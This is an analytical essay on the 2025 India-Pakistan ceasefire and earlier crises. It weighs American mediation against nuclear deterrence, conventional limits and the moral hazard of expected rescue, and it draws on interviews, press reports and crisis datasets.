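McClafferty and Clary differ on several points, most of which are easy to reconcile. McClafferty lists Rubio's call to Munir under both 9 and 10 May. It was probably one call, since the State Department published its summary at 11 p.m. on 9 May in Washington, which was 8 a.m. on 10 May in Pakistan, though the call itself must have been somewhat earlier. McClafferty puts the Nur Khan strike at about 2:00 and Clary at about 2:30. The best evidence is from a retired government employee living near the base, who told Reuters he heard the first explosion at 2:09 and remembered the time because he was about to make a phone call. McClafferty also counts eleven air bases among India's targets, but at least three of the eleven sites on Clary's list were radar stations.

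The disagreement about 1:10 is more serious because it concerns who attacked first that night. McClafferty writes that India's strikes began then. Clary quotes Indian officials as saying that high-speed missiles attacked Indian air bases from about that time. Pakistan maintains that it fired only after India had hit its bases. The interception near Sirsa suggests otherwise if the missile was a Pakistani Fatah-II, as some Indian newspapers reported, but Pakistan has not confirmed this. Clary thought the night so confusing that neither government could have been sure "whose turn it was".

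### Nur Khan and the nuclear meeting

Nur Khan air base is in Rawalpindi, close enough to Islamabad that the explosions woke people in the capital. It is just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, told Reuters that the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate".

India certainly meant to show that it could reach the seat of Pakistan's government. Air Marshal Bharti, who directed India's air operations, reminded reporters afterwards that "Chaklala is Islamabad", using the name of the military district around the base. But India struck a mile from the nuclear headquarters and did not attack the headquarters itself, and Clary found little evidence for a rumour that it had also struck a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The greater danger was that Pakistan might mistake the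 strike for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear command, though nobody has shown that its leaders did.

The reported meeting of the National Command Authority is harder to interpret. Officials said that Shehbaz Sharif, the prime minister and brother of the Sharif who met Clinton in 1999, had called the meeting. About three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that no meeting was scheduled. Michael Kugelman, an analyst in Washington, told Reuters that the announcement may have been an indirect appeal for outside mediation. If so, it fits Yusuf's theory of brokered bargaining. The announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, or the call may have persuaded Pakistan to drop the meeting. Both could be true, and the events were too close together to tell from the record. Dar later said there had been no cause for nuclear concern.

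### What the calls and the hotline each did

Rubio told each government that the other was ready to stop. Dar told Reuters that when Rubio said the Indians were willing, he replied, "ask them to stop, we will stop". An Indian official said that Rubio told Jaishankar the Pakistanis would stop firing if India did. Each government could therefore believe, or at least say, that it was accepting an offer from the other.

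Rubio had some basis for telling Dar this. India had said since 7 May that it would only respond to Pakistani attacks, and its officials repeated the offer in their briefing on the morning of 10 May. But Pakistan, which had just fired missiles in retaliation for strikes on its air bases, may have found the offer easier to accept from Rubio than from an Indian spokesman.

Rubio also offered American help in starting "constructive talks" to avoid future conflicts. Clary regards this offer as an inducement to Pakistan, although it sounds like routine diplomatic language. Clinton's promise about the Lahore talks served a similar purpose in 1999.

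The hotline had done little until then. India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that he had contacted his Pakistani counterpart after the strikes of 7 May to explain them, but that Pakistan turned down his request for a call. The Pakistani spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said instead that India had asked for a ceasefire and Pakistan had promised to reply "after our retribution". Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* quotes these remarks from a press conference on 11 May. Some of McClafferty's interviewees remembered both sides using the hotline throughout the crisis. If so, they apparently used it for messages, because the first conversation between the two DGMOs in India's official timeline was at 12:45 on 10 May.

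Clary cites Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to the Modi government, as saying that Jaishankar told Rubio any proposal had to come through the military channel. This suited India because its officers could settle the ceasefire directly with Pakistan's, and the government could truthfully say that no American had taken part in that conversation. The DGMOs agreed that the two militaries would stop firing and set the time. American officials told Treene that they had not helped draft the agreement and had left the details to the two countries.

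The Wire, an Indian news site, divides the credit similarly. It accepts that the DGMOs worked out the mechanics without an outside mediator, but argues that a political process pushed by Washington got them talking.

### Three accounts of the same ceasefire

Trump announced that India and Pakistan had agreed to stop fighting after "a long night of talks mediated by the United States". Minutes later Rubio added that the two countries would begin talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. Sharif thanked Trump, Vance and Rubio and credited the United States with "facilitating this outcome", in a statement quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Can Trump-brokered Pakistan-India ceasefire hold?* India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire without mentioning the United States, and India said in a statement that the two countries had worked it out directly.

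The sequence of events supports the American claim that Rubio helped to end the fighting, but not everything Trump and Rubio said about it. Indian officials quickly denied having agreed to talks on broad issues or at a neutral site. Rubio may have overstated an ambiguous Indian answer to please Pakistan, or, as Clary suggests, the two governments may have arranged the denial in advance.

Chaudhry's account for Pakistan was that it answered India's request for a hotline call only after carrying out its own retaliatory strikes and receiving appeals from other countries, which he did not name. This fits the timing of the calls. It also suited Pakistan to present the ceasefire as a favour to the United States, because it could then avoid admitting that Indian strikes had forced it to stop.

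India argues that no mediator was needed because Pakistan asked it directly for a ceasefire, and cites the hotline call at 8:45, when Pakistan's DGMO tried to reach Ghai. But Rubio had spoken to Munir at least 45 minutes earlier. Clary thinks Rubio probably persuaded Munir in that call to seek a ceasefire, or persuaded Dar in a call soon afterwards. So American diplomacy was probably part of the reason Pakistan made its request to India. Pakistan might have called anyway, since India had just bombed its air bases, and Gupta reports that Pakistan feared an attack on the port of Karachi.

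In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, who was India's most senior military officer during the fighting, gave a fuller version of the Indian account. In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), he said that India kept Pakistan waiting because it wanted to achieve its military objectives first, and that it had planned more waves of strikes. The delay is plausible, because four hours passed between Pakistan's first attempt to call and the first conversation between the DGMOs. He also said that India wanted to deliver the last strike in any escalation, according to Hindustan Times' *'Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…'* (2026).

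Chauhan said that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had succeeded and had restored its pride. His claim weakens the usual Indian account, in which Pakistan stopped simply because India had overpowered it. Clary had suggested something similar in 2025, noting that Pakistan's leaders were talking to Rubio before they could have known how little damage their missiles had done.

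Trump announced the ceasefire 35 minutes before India did, which is awkward for anyone who denies an American role. In response, Chauhan hinted that Pakistan had passed the details to Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *'It didn't leak from us'* (2026). Business Today's *'No third party involved; we didn't leak ceasefire details to US'* (2026) reports that he also insisted that the two DGMOs decide ceasefire terms and that no third party was involved. Pakistan may well have told the Americans that the deal was done, which could explain how Trump knew the outcome, but it would not explain why Rubio was involved. By then he had been speaking to both governments for hours, and the State Department had published a summary of his call with Jaishankar.

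All three accounts focus more on why Pakistan stopped than on why India did. If Chauhan is right that India had more strikes ready, it stopped without launching them. It may have achieved what it wanted, or decided that another round was not worth the danger. American pressure may also have mattered, but no Indian official has said so, and Modi's answer to Vance gave little sign that it did. The evidence of American influence is therefore stronger for Pakistan than for India.

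### Saudi Arabia, Iran, Britain and China

Many other governments tried to help, "three dozen" by Dar's count. Adel al-Jubeir, the Saudi minister whose trip to Islamabad in 2019 came too late to matter, was in Delhi within hours of the first strikes in 2025 and met Sharif soon afterwards. Iran's foreign minister also visited both capitals around the start of the fighting. Clary could not establish whether either man carried an important message, or whether the Saudis offered Pakistan money for restraint.

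Madan writes that Britain pressed both sides to de-escalate, and McClafferty says the United Arab Emirates also urged restraint. Neither describes a British or Emirati call that changed a decision. Indian diplomats told the BBC that the two countries' national security advisers had a direct channel, as in 2019. Pakistan had appointed its intelligence chief, Asim Malik, as national security adviser shortly before the fighting, apparently to revive that channel. Pakistani civilian officials first said the advisers were in contact, but the military then denied any direct talks.

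China's role is the least clear. Its foreign ministry made public statements on the fighting on 7 and 10 May, but Clary does not know whether China pressed Pakistan in private. China had supplied the fighter aircraft, air-to-air missiles and air defences that Pakistan used against India, which gave it leverage that the United States lacked. Supplying those weapons would also have made India reluctant to accept China as a mediator.

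Rubio is the only outsider whom both Indian and Pakistani officials describe as carrying the offer to stop firing. Gupta reports that after Rubio's call to Jaishankar, India ignored calls from Dar and from Pakistan's traditional allies. Other countries may still have been important, since private diplomacy leaves few traces.

### Did Trump threaten tariffs?

Trump says he stopped the war himself by threatening both countries' trade. Soon after the ceasefire, he said he had offered them more trade if they made peace and threatened to cut off trade if they did not. India replied that trade had never come up in its conversations with American officials.

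Trump's account of the threat has since become more specific, and the tariff he cites has grown. At the end of July 2026, he said he had threatened a 250 per cent tariff, according to ANI's *Trump Says Tariff Threat Ended India-Pakistan War* (2026). He said both countries were "very angry" but called a day later to agree not to go to war. By early December he was citing 300 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Takes Credit For Ending 2025 India-Pak Military Conflict Again* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Claims Again That Threat of Tariffs Stopped India-Pak Conflict* (2026) also reported the December claim, which India continues to reject.

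There is little sign that Trump threatened to tax both countries' exports in time to bring about the ceasefire, though such a threat could in theory have worked, since it would have penalised both sides for fighting. In the published accounts, the American officials who described the diplomacy to CNN and Reuters within days of the ceasefire mentioned Vance's call, an off-ramp and Rubio's overnight phone calls, but not tariffs. Neither Clary nor McClafferty records a call from Trump to Modi or Sharif on 9 or 10 May. Someone else could have delivered the threat, but no Indian or Pakistani official has described receiving it.

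The ceasefire that Trump claims to have brokered was narrow. Michigan Public (2025) reported that its terms were unclear and that India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty would stay in force, along with the visa bans and the cuts to embassy staff. Within hours, each side accused the other of violations. The two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) spoke again on 12 May, and the fighting did not resume.

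## Was it mediation that kept these crises limited?

American officials helped end the crises of 1999, 2001–02, 2019 and 2025. But India and Pakistan also feared nuclear war, lacked the forces for a quick victory and often fought for limited aims. Any of these could have kept the fighting limited without American mediation.

### The case for nuclear deterrence

Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty made the best-known case for deterrence in their book *Fearful Symmetry* (2005). They considered three reasons why India and Pakistan had avoided all-out war in their crises since the 1980s: American diplomacy, the lack of a decisive conventional advantage on either side, and fear that a war would turn nuclear. They gave the most weight to the fear of nuclear war.

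Vipin Narang, as summarised by Yusuf and Zeb, made a related argument about the 2008 Mumbai crisis. Pakistan keeps open the option of answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, a posture Narang calls asymmetric escalation. In his view, this posture stopped Indian leaders from choosing any retaliation large enough to be militarily effective. Pakistan made no nuclear threat during the crisis, so if Narang is right, its weapons and doctrine deterred India without one. This makes the argument hard to test, because there is no specific event after which we would expect India's position to have changed.

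Comparing the crises gives better evidence. American involvement was intense in 2002, slight in 2016, and late in 2019 and 2025, yet India stopped short of sending an army across the international border every time. Even in May 2025, McClafferty notes, India was careful not to mobilise its ground forces in a way that threatened an invasion, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. India was already showing this caution before Vance called Modi. Nuclear weapons explain this consistent restraint better than American pressure does, because only the weapons were present in every crisis.

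One problem with giving deterrence all the credit is that India and Pakistan went through at least four significant crises between the 1971 war and the 1998 nuclear tests, by Yusuf's count, and none became a major war. Defenders of deterrence can reply that both countries were developing nuclear weapons for much of that time, but the long period without a major war began before either had declared an arsenal.

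Second, deterrence does not explain where each crisis stopped below the upper limit. India used more force in 2019 than in 2016, and more again in 2025, while Pakistan was modernising its arsenal. According to McClafferty, most Pakistani experts reject the idea that nuclear weapons leave room for conventional fighting. They say Pakistan's doctrine is meant to deter large conventional attacks too, and that it worked in 2025. It may have deterred an invasion, but India still hit at least eleven military sites with missiles.

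### Conventional limits, limited aims and self-restraint

Conventional forces explain some of India's restraint. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistan's leaders have counted on their conventional forces to deter India. In 2008, Pakistan's leaders had already chosen Indian military sites to hit with conventional weapons as soon as India struck. The explanation fits 2002 best, though India's military prospects worsened while it waited, and it waited partly because the United States asked it to. It is weaker for 2025 because, according to General Chauhan, India still had more waves of strikes planned when it stopped.

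Governments also stop when they have what they want. Pakistan wanted to show in 2019 that it would answer an Indian air strike, and it had done so by the afternoon of 27 February. But leaders can redefine their aims afterwards to match the result. Indian officials present the 2025 ceasefire as the end of a successful operation, while Yusuf and Zeb believe that India stopped before it felt it had met its objectives.

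Orders issued before the fighting are better evidence of self-restraint than later claims of success. In 1999 India ordered its air force not to cross the Line of Control. In 2019 Pakistan told its pilots to drop their weapons well away from their targets. Pakistan's leaders gave that order without informing Washington, so no mediator can claim direct credit for it.

The Indian order is less clear-cut. Yusuf argues that India limited its actions in 1999 partly to keep international goodwill, so that outside powers would make Pakistan withdraw. If so, the expectation of mediation helped restrain India before the mediator had said anything.

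### Mutual confidence

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that works on nuclear risks, combines several of these explanations. In its framework, India and Pakistan have contained their crises through "mutual confidence". Each trusts that the other will not force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. The shared fear of nuclear war creates this confidence, and four mechanisms reinforce it:

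- outside powers that take on part of the work of controlling escalation
- confidence-building measures, such as the DGMO hotline
- stories of success that let both governments stop without seeming to back down
- "intimate enmity", BASIC's term for close ties of history and culture alongside lasting hostility

McClafferty used her 30 interviews to apply the framework to May 2025, and she found every mechanism at work except intimate enmity. American intervention was the most visible. She cites eight interviewees as saying that the crisis restored Pakistan's trust in the United States as a go-between, after the events of 2019 had damaged it. But she cites ten as saying that nobody yet knows what off-ramp the Americans proposed. Her interviewees were better able to judge how the American role looked from Delhi or Islamabad than what effect it had.

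McClafferty cites nine interviewees on the value of confidence-building measures. Some pointed to the 1988 agreement on nuclear facilities, which held throughout the fighting but does not cover air bases that may also house nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles. There were many success stories on both sides, but McClafferty found no evidence that the measures were decisive.

The framework is useful because it treats the mediator as one of several factors. But it does not establish how much each factor matters, or what would have happened without one of them. Confidence is also hard to observe separately from the restraint it is supposed to explain. McClafferty's own findings further complicate the framework, because both sides thought they could control escalation in 2025, and this belief encouraged them to take larger conventional risks. The confidence that helps governments stop escalating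 may also lead them to use more force at the start.

### A test of timing

Each explanation predicts a different time for a government to change course. If mediation mattered, a government would change its behaviour soon after an outsider intervened, and in a direction that went against its stated aims. If deterrence mattered more, a government would avoid the most dangerous actions from the start, whether or not an outsider intervened. If conventional limits mattered, a government would drop an attack when its military prospects worsened. If a government had achieved its aims, it would stop then, even if nobody asked it to.

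The table applies the first prediction to the main interventions in the four crises.

| Intervention | What happened next | Against that side's aims? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton meets Sharif, 4 July 1999 | Sharif agrees to withdraw the same day | Yes: he gives up the heights and gets no deadline on Kashmir | Pakistan was losing ground |
| Americans ask India to wait, January 2002 | India postpones its attack, according to Mishra | Partly: Pakistan had met only some Indian demands | Other Indian officials doubt that a major attack was coming |
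| Armitage brings Musharraf's pledge, June 2002 | India starts to stand down within 72 hours | Partly: India accepts a promise it had heard before | Mishra dates the decision ten days earlier |
| Americans advise Pakistan not to retaliate, 26 February 2019 | Pakistan strikes the next day | No change to explain | |
| Americans call both sides, 27–28 February 2019 | Pakistan announces the pilot's release | No: it had already retaliated | India's missile threat |
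| Vance calls Modi, 9 May 2025 | India strikes air bases within hours | No change to explain | |
| Rubio calls both sides, 10 May 2025 | Pakistan seeks a ceasefire that morning and India agrees in the afternoon | Pakistan: no. India: disputed | Both thought they had done enough |

Only the Kargil meeting clearly passes both parts of the test. Sharif had refused to withdraw for a month, but he agreed to withdraw within hours of meeting Clinton, on terms he had gone to Washington to avoid. However, he made the trip because he was already in trouble.

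January 2002 is the next best case. Yusuf adds some support for Mishra's account, writing that American satellite images showed Indian forces had moved into positions for war, and that this set off the burst of diplomacy that reportedly held them back. The Americans were acting on their own evidence rather than on Indian threats, some of which were for show.

Rubio's calls in 2025 came at a time when they could have helped stop the fighting, but it is harder to judge whether India stopped short of its aims. Yusuf and Zeb think India's abrupt agreement to stop, with objectives unfinished, shows how much it cared about American preferences. They also write that India seems to have sought American support as Pakistan began to retaliate, though no Indian official has confirmed this. But India had been offering since 7 May to stop if Pakistan did, so the ceasefire matched its public position.

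In the 2019 and 2025 crises, the Americans were much better at helping governments stop than at persuading them not to take the next step. Their requests failed when one side still intended to strike back. Pakistan would not leave Balakot unanswered, and Modi would not promise Vance restraint while he expected another Pakistani attack. Similar requests succeeded within a day, once both sides had hit back.

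The test can overstate the effect of mediation because outsiders press hardest when a crisis is at its worst, and some calming would often follow anyway. It can also understate the effect. If India held back in 1999 to win American help, its restraint came before the intervention, so the table does not count it as a result of American involvement.

### What happens in other crises

Statistical studies compare many more crises than South Asia has had. Most use data from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which catalogues crises since the end of the First World War. ICB's *Version 16* has separate datasets on crises and on the states involved. According to figures that Fey and Ramsay cite, a third party mediated in 30 per cent of crises between 1918 and 1996. Outsiders have therefore been far more active between India and Pakistan than usual.

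Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, found that crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise and a formal agreement. They also found that mediated crises were shorter, but that result came from experiments in which people played negotiators, not from the historical record. This is weak evidence that mediators shorten real crises, because the volunteers had no armies or voters to consider.

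The mediator's approach also matters. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared mediation styles using ICB data for 1918–2001. Manipulation, or using rewards and penalties, had the strongest effect on whether the sides reached a formal agreement and whether the crisis eased. Facilitation, or helping the sides communicate, did most to reduce tension in the long run. The United States relied on manipulation in 1999 and secured a quick withdrawal, but India and Pakistan were mobilising against each other again within two and a half years.

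*Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) offers an explanation for this kind of relapse. A mediator can create artificial incentives to settle, which weaken as the mediator's influence fades and the two sides' demands change. In the earlier bargaining example, state A accepted a low offer only because a third party threatened to penalize it. Once that threat lapses, the settlement no longer satisfies A.

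The data fit this argument, though not all studies agree. According to Pospieszna and Schneider (2011), Beardsley found a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years after a mediated crisis and a higher risk later. They contrast this with an earlier study by Suzanne Werner, who found that mediation made no difference to how long peace lasted after a war. Averaging across the whole period could hide an effect that changes direction over time.

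A higher risk in later years also does not mean that mediation leaves the two sides worse off overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mediated settlement has a 4 per cent chance of breaking down each year for the first five years and a 10 per cent chance each year after that, while an unmediated settlement has an 8 per cent chance every year. After ten years, 48 per cent of the mediated settlements would still hold, against 43 per cent of the unmediated ones. The mediated settlements would fall behind only after about fifteen years.

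When they reanalysed Beardsley's data, Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg distinguished the risk in a given year from the share of settlements that survive. In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley agreed that counting surviving settlements shows the trade-off more clearly. He also accepted that mediation without rewards or penalties did less for lasting peace than he had first found, but maintained that almost all his original conclusions still held.

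Mediators do not choose crises at random, which is a problem for all of these estimates. Suppose there are 100 easy crises, of which 80 per cent would end quickly without mediation, and 100 hard ones, of which 30 per cent would. Mediation raises the chance of a quick end by ten percentage points in either kind, but mediators enter 60 of the hard crises and only 10 of the easy ones.

| | Mediated | Unmediated |
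|---|---|---|
| Easy crises that end quickly | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard crises that end quickly | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All crises that end quickly | 33 of 70 (47%) | 84 of 130 (65%) |

Comparing only the totals would suggest that mediation did harm, although it helped in both kinds of crisis. Mediators can also look more effective than they are, because governments often accept one when they already want to stop and need political cover, as Sharif did in 1999. Such crises would have ended fairly soon anyway.

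Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between crises, such as the level of violence, but not for a leader's private wish to settle. In *Mediation, Military and Money*, Rohner (2022) reviewed research mostly on civil wars and concluded that showing a causal effect of mediation "has proven difficult". The same problem affects crises between states. Very few of the crises since 1918 were between two nuclear powers, so averages across all of them are useful but not conclusive evidence about South Asia.

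### How deterrence and mediation depend on each other

Scholars have often treated nuclear deterrence and mediation as competing explanations for why these crises stayed limited. Yusuf describes a split between deterrence "optimists", who credit the weapons, and "pessimists", who credit outsiders. In his theory of brokered bargaining, both are part of one process, because fear of nuclear war also leads third parties to intervene.

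Fear of escalation can make an outsider act quickly. In May 2025, Vance called Modi only a day after dismissing the war. That fear clearly changed American policy, even if the intelligence behind the call did not concern nuclear weapons.

Mediators can also strengthen deterrence, which is safer when each side knows what the other is doing. If Pompeo is right, American officials corrected a false nuclear alarm in 2019. McClafferty writes that the United States has traditionally persuaded each side that the other will choose restraint.

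It is impossible to separate how much American mediation and the fear of nuclear war each did to keep these crises limited. The United States would have had less reason to intervene if India and Pakistan had not had nuclear weapons. Without US intervention, the two countries would still have feared nuclear war, but they would have had to rely more on direct contacts that they often neglected or distrusted.

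### Three answers

The claim that mediation ends crises has good support. American pressure largely explains when and how Pakistan agreed to leave Kargil, and American calls probably hastened the 2025 ceasefire. In June 2002 and in 2019, the Americans helped India and Pakistan end crises that at least one of them already wanted to end. Mediation is also statistically associated with agreement in the wider record of crises. But the 2016 Uri crisis suggests that the two countries can sometimes stop a small crisis with little help, especially when one of them can deny that anything happened.

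There is much less evidence that mediation limits the violence. The best evidence comes from January 2002, and it rests heavily on Mishra's word. In 2019 and 2025 the Americans asked for restraint, but the next attack came anyway. Fear of nuclear war and the risks of a conventional invasion better explain why India has not sent its army across the border. American influence may have mattered more at lower levels of force. India's strikes grew as Washington became more tolerant of them, though by then India also had a more hawkish government and better weapons.

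It is uncertain whether these crises would have been worse without mediation. They plausibly would have been in 1999, when India might have crossed the Line of Control, and in January 2002. Yusuf writes that later in the 2001–02 stand-off the Americans did not know that India's army had planned an all-out offensive, so they may have helped prevent a larger war than they feared. But every crisis since 1998 has stayed limited, so there is no case in which mediation failed and a major war followed.

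## Does the expectation of rescue make crises more dangerous?

Each time outsiders help end a crisis, India and Pakistan have more reason to expect help in the next one. Yusuf argues in his 2018 book that this creates a moral hazard that makes crises more likely to recur, because the two countries have less reason to avoid a crisis if they expect help.

### How a safety net can raise the risk

Suppose a leader is considering an air strike. He values a strike that stays limited at 10, one that grows into a major war at −200, and doing nothing at 0. He puts the chance of a major war at 10 per cent, so the strike's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and he holds back.

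Now suppose he believes an outsider would stop four out of five of the fights that would otherwise get out of control. He now puts the chance of a major war at 2 per cent, so he values the strike at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 and orders it. If the outsider can really stop only half of those fights, the true risk is 5 per cent and the strike is worth −0.5, so he would not have ordered it had he known the odds.

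Mediation can make major war more likely even when it works as well as a leader expects. Suppose that without a mediator, a leader would order a strike on a rival after 10 of every 100 terrorist attacks, and 10 per cent of strikes would lead to major war. That is one major war per 100 attacks. If mediation cuts the share of strikes that lead to major war to 2 per cent, but the leader now strikes after 80 of every 100 attacks, there would be 1.6 major wars. If the leader strikes after only 40, there would be 0.8. With these numbers, mediation raises the risk of major war only if it makes strikes more than five times as common.

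### Kargil and 2001–02

The clearest evidence of moral hazard comes from Kargil. In Yusuf's account, a false hope of outside support helped lead Pakistan into the conflict. Clinton intervened, but he made Pakistan withdraw. Pakistan's heavy losses may have discouraged another attempt, much as an insurance deductible discourages carelessness. None of the five later crises began with Pakistani soldiers seizing territory.

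Yusuf also thinks that India mobilised its army in 2001–02 partly because it counted on outside support. Its belief that Washington would stop Pakistan from using nuclear weapons was more dangerous, because it made a large war look safer than it was. But too little faith in a mediator can also be dangerous. Yusuf suggests that in 1999 India underestimated American leverage over Pakistan, or doubted that Washington would use it, and came close to widening the war as a result.

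### Nuclear signals meant for Washington

A state can also try to bring a rescuer in. Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic nuclear posture. A weaker nuclear state hints that it is preparing its weapons so that a stronger patron, fearing nuclear war, will intervene. Narang argued that Pakistan had this posture before its 1998 tests and then switched to asymmetric escalation, in which it threatens to use nuclear weapons first.

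Pakistan may have kept using nuclear signals to draw in the United States even after it changed its nuclear posture. Clary's Stimson Center study, citing Narang, says that Pakistan seems to have aimed some past changes in its nuclear readiness mainly at the Americans. Carnegie Endowment (2017) goes further, claiming that Pakistan's army believes nuclear coercion brings foreign pressure on India to make concessions, including on territory. If the army does believe this, it has had little encouragement from the crises since 1998. Outsiders made Pakistan withdraw in 1999 and pressed it to act against militants in 2002 and 2008.

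Yusuf and Zeb find that provocative references to nuclear weapons became rarer with each crisis after 1998. They suggest that Pakistan's leaders worried in 2008 that too much sabre-rattling would push Washington towards India. A catalytic posture therefore has a built-in limit, because a patron that feels manipulated may side with the other country.

### Mumbai, 2008: restraint and a hoax call

The Mumbai attack was a stronger provocation than most later ones, but India did not strike. *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012) draws on interviews with American officials. One diplomat in Delhi recalled that the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, was pushing for a military response while the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, urged restraint. The Americans played for time, sent investigators to help India and shared evidence with both governments. They had no backup plan. The paper calls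 the American effort exemplary, but concludes that it succeeded largely because India's leaders did not want to risk an open-ended war.

The hoax call to Pakistan's president showed how much both governments relied on Washington. When Condoleezza Rice heard that Mukherjee had supposedly threatened war, she could not reach him by phone and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing to attack. When she did reach him, he asked indignantly whether he would be in Calcutta if he were preparing for war. Pakistani officials were still worried, and asked China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to help convey their concerns to Washington. The hoax caller had also tried to reach President Bush, but the White House switchboard did not put him through.

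Pakistan's foreign minister was visiting India when the Mumbai attack began, yet an American had to establish that India had not threatened war. This suggests a less obvious form of moral hazard, in which governments neglect their own precautions. Yusuf (2025) writes in *Has the U.S. Prevented Another India-Pakistan War?* that India and Pakistan lack strong crisis channels of their own and have counted on third parties instead. Mistrust of direct contact is another reason they lack these channels.

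### Uri, 2016: a mild American response

In January 2016 militants attacked an Indian air base at Pathankot. Modi did not retaliate, and critics in India faulted him for it. After the Uri attack that September, he sent commandos across the Line of Control and then announced the raid. Yusuf and Zeb suggest that he did not tell Washington beforehand because the Americans might have tried to stop him, which would have forced him to either disappoint his voters or defy the United States.

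Afterwards India assured the Americans that it would go no further. In earlier crises Washington had opposed any use of force, but this time it did not criticise the raid and even hinted that India had been within its rights. Pakistan took foreign ambassadors to the area to support its claim that nothing had happened.

Yusuf and Zeb argue that the episode may have taught India that it could use limited force and rely on Washington to hold Pakistan back, which would be moral hazard. But the mild response also showed that India would lose little American goodwill over a raid, which would make another one more attractive even to a leader who expected no help. Modi also publicized the raid, so voters would expect him to do at least as much after the next attack.

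### From no strike to missiles

The table draws on Yusuf's 2025 article and on Yusuf and Zeb.

| Crisis | American position before India acted | India's action | Pakistan's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Asked India not to act hastily | No strike | Military alert; arrests of militants |
| 2016 | Not told of the raid | Commando raid near the Line of Control | Denied that it had happened |
| 2019 | Supported India's right to defend itself | Air strike beyond Kashmir | Air strikes in Indian-held Kashmir |
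| 2025 | Trump stayed aloof; Rubio urged restraint | Missile strikes in Punjab, then on air bases | Drones and ballistic missiles |

The pattern fits moral hazard until 2025. On 25 April that year, Trump said of India and Pakistan that "they'll get it figured out one way or the other". Yusuf argued on 5 May that this detachment had weakened India's resolve to use force, though he warned that Modi's own rhetoric had put Modi under pressure to act. India struck two days later. In 2026 Yusuf and Zeb wrote that India could have taken the same remark as a sign that Washington would stand back if India attacked. The remark has now been used to explain both restraint and attack, which makes the explanation hard to test. If India had been counting on rescue, Trump's lack of interest should have made it more cautious, unless it assumed that he would change his mind once the fighting became serious.

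### Is a rising ceiling still a ceiling?

The answer depends on which limit on escalation one means. The upper limit, which rules out an invasion across the international border and the use of nuclear weapons, has held since 1998. But the force India uses below that limit has increased since 2008 and moved closer to it.

The rise is also less steady if we start earlier. Kargil was a ground war that lasted weeks, and in 2002 India massed an army for an invasion it never launched. India has since moved to smaller operations that it is willing to carry out. Missiles that reach deep into Punjab are more alarming than a commando raid, but less alarming than tank divisions crossing the border.

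A slope is a better image for escalation than a ceiling. The Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling compared escalation to a curved slope on which a state might slip. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* adds thick fog, so that a government can learn how steep the slope is only by stepping forward. A crisis that ends safely shows that the last step was survivable, but not how dangerous the next one would be.

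Six crises that ended safely do not prove that the risk is small. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of major war, the chance of all six ending safely would still have been about 74 per cent (0.95<sup>6</sup>). With a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be 94 per cent. Leaders cannot tell from these six outcomes alone which of these risks they have been running.

### Other reasons for the rise in force

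Domestic politics may explain India's decisions as much as any hope of rescue. Yusuf and Zeb regard domestic pressure as the main driver of those decisions in 2019, shortly before an election. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that the rewards of these confrontations may lie at home, since neither country has gained much abroad. Pakistan has not won Kashmir, and India has not ended Pakistani support for militants. But Singh also faced an election within months of the Mumbai attack, and he held back, so an approaching election is not a sufficient explanation. The leader and his supporters must matter too.

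New weapons have also made strikes easier to order. South Asian Voices' *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* explains that stand-off weapons, such as cruise missiles and drones, let a state hit distant targets without risking soldiers or pilots. This helps explain the 2025 strikes, but not the 2016 raid, which used men on foot.

Closer ties between India and the United States made Washington more tolerant of India's use of force. The Bulwark's *Can Trump Handle the India-Pakistan Crisis?* argues that American officials should have foreseen in 2019 that Pakistan would retaliate.

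These causes are hard to separate because they developed over the same period. Modi has been prime minister in all three crises in which India struck, while India's weapons improved and the United States, at least until 2025, moved closer to India.

In 2012, Nayak and Krepon also warned that India would be more inclined to strike if it lost faith in Washington's influence over Pakistan. This is compatible with moral hazard, though it seems to contradict it, because India wants a mediator both to press Pakistan to act against militants and to help stop a war that gets out of hand. Confidence in American pressure gives India a reason not to use force, while confidence that Washington will stop a war makes force look safer. India would therefore be most tempted to strike if it had given up on American pressure but still expected help in stopping a war. Its behaviour in 2016 and 2019 is consistent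 with this, though the other causes could explain it too.

### What analysts expect next

By early December 2026, India and Pakistan had not fought again on the scale of May 2025. The most serious reported clash came on 18 July 2026, when Indian troops exchanged fire for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control. NDTV called it the first major breach of the ceasefire, according to the Russian report *Exchange of Fire on the Line Between India and Pakistan* (Kunitsyna, 2026). NDTV's sources said the troops had stopped militants from crossing. Relations have stayed poor enough that an Indian parliamentary committee chose to review them in 2026–27, according to Outlook India's *Parliamentary Panel To Review India-Pakistan Ties In 2026-27* (2026).

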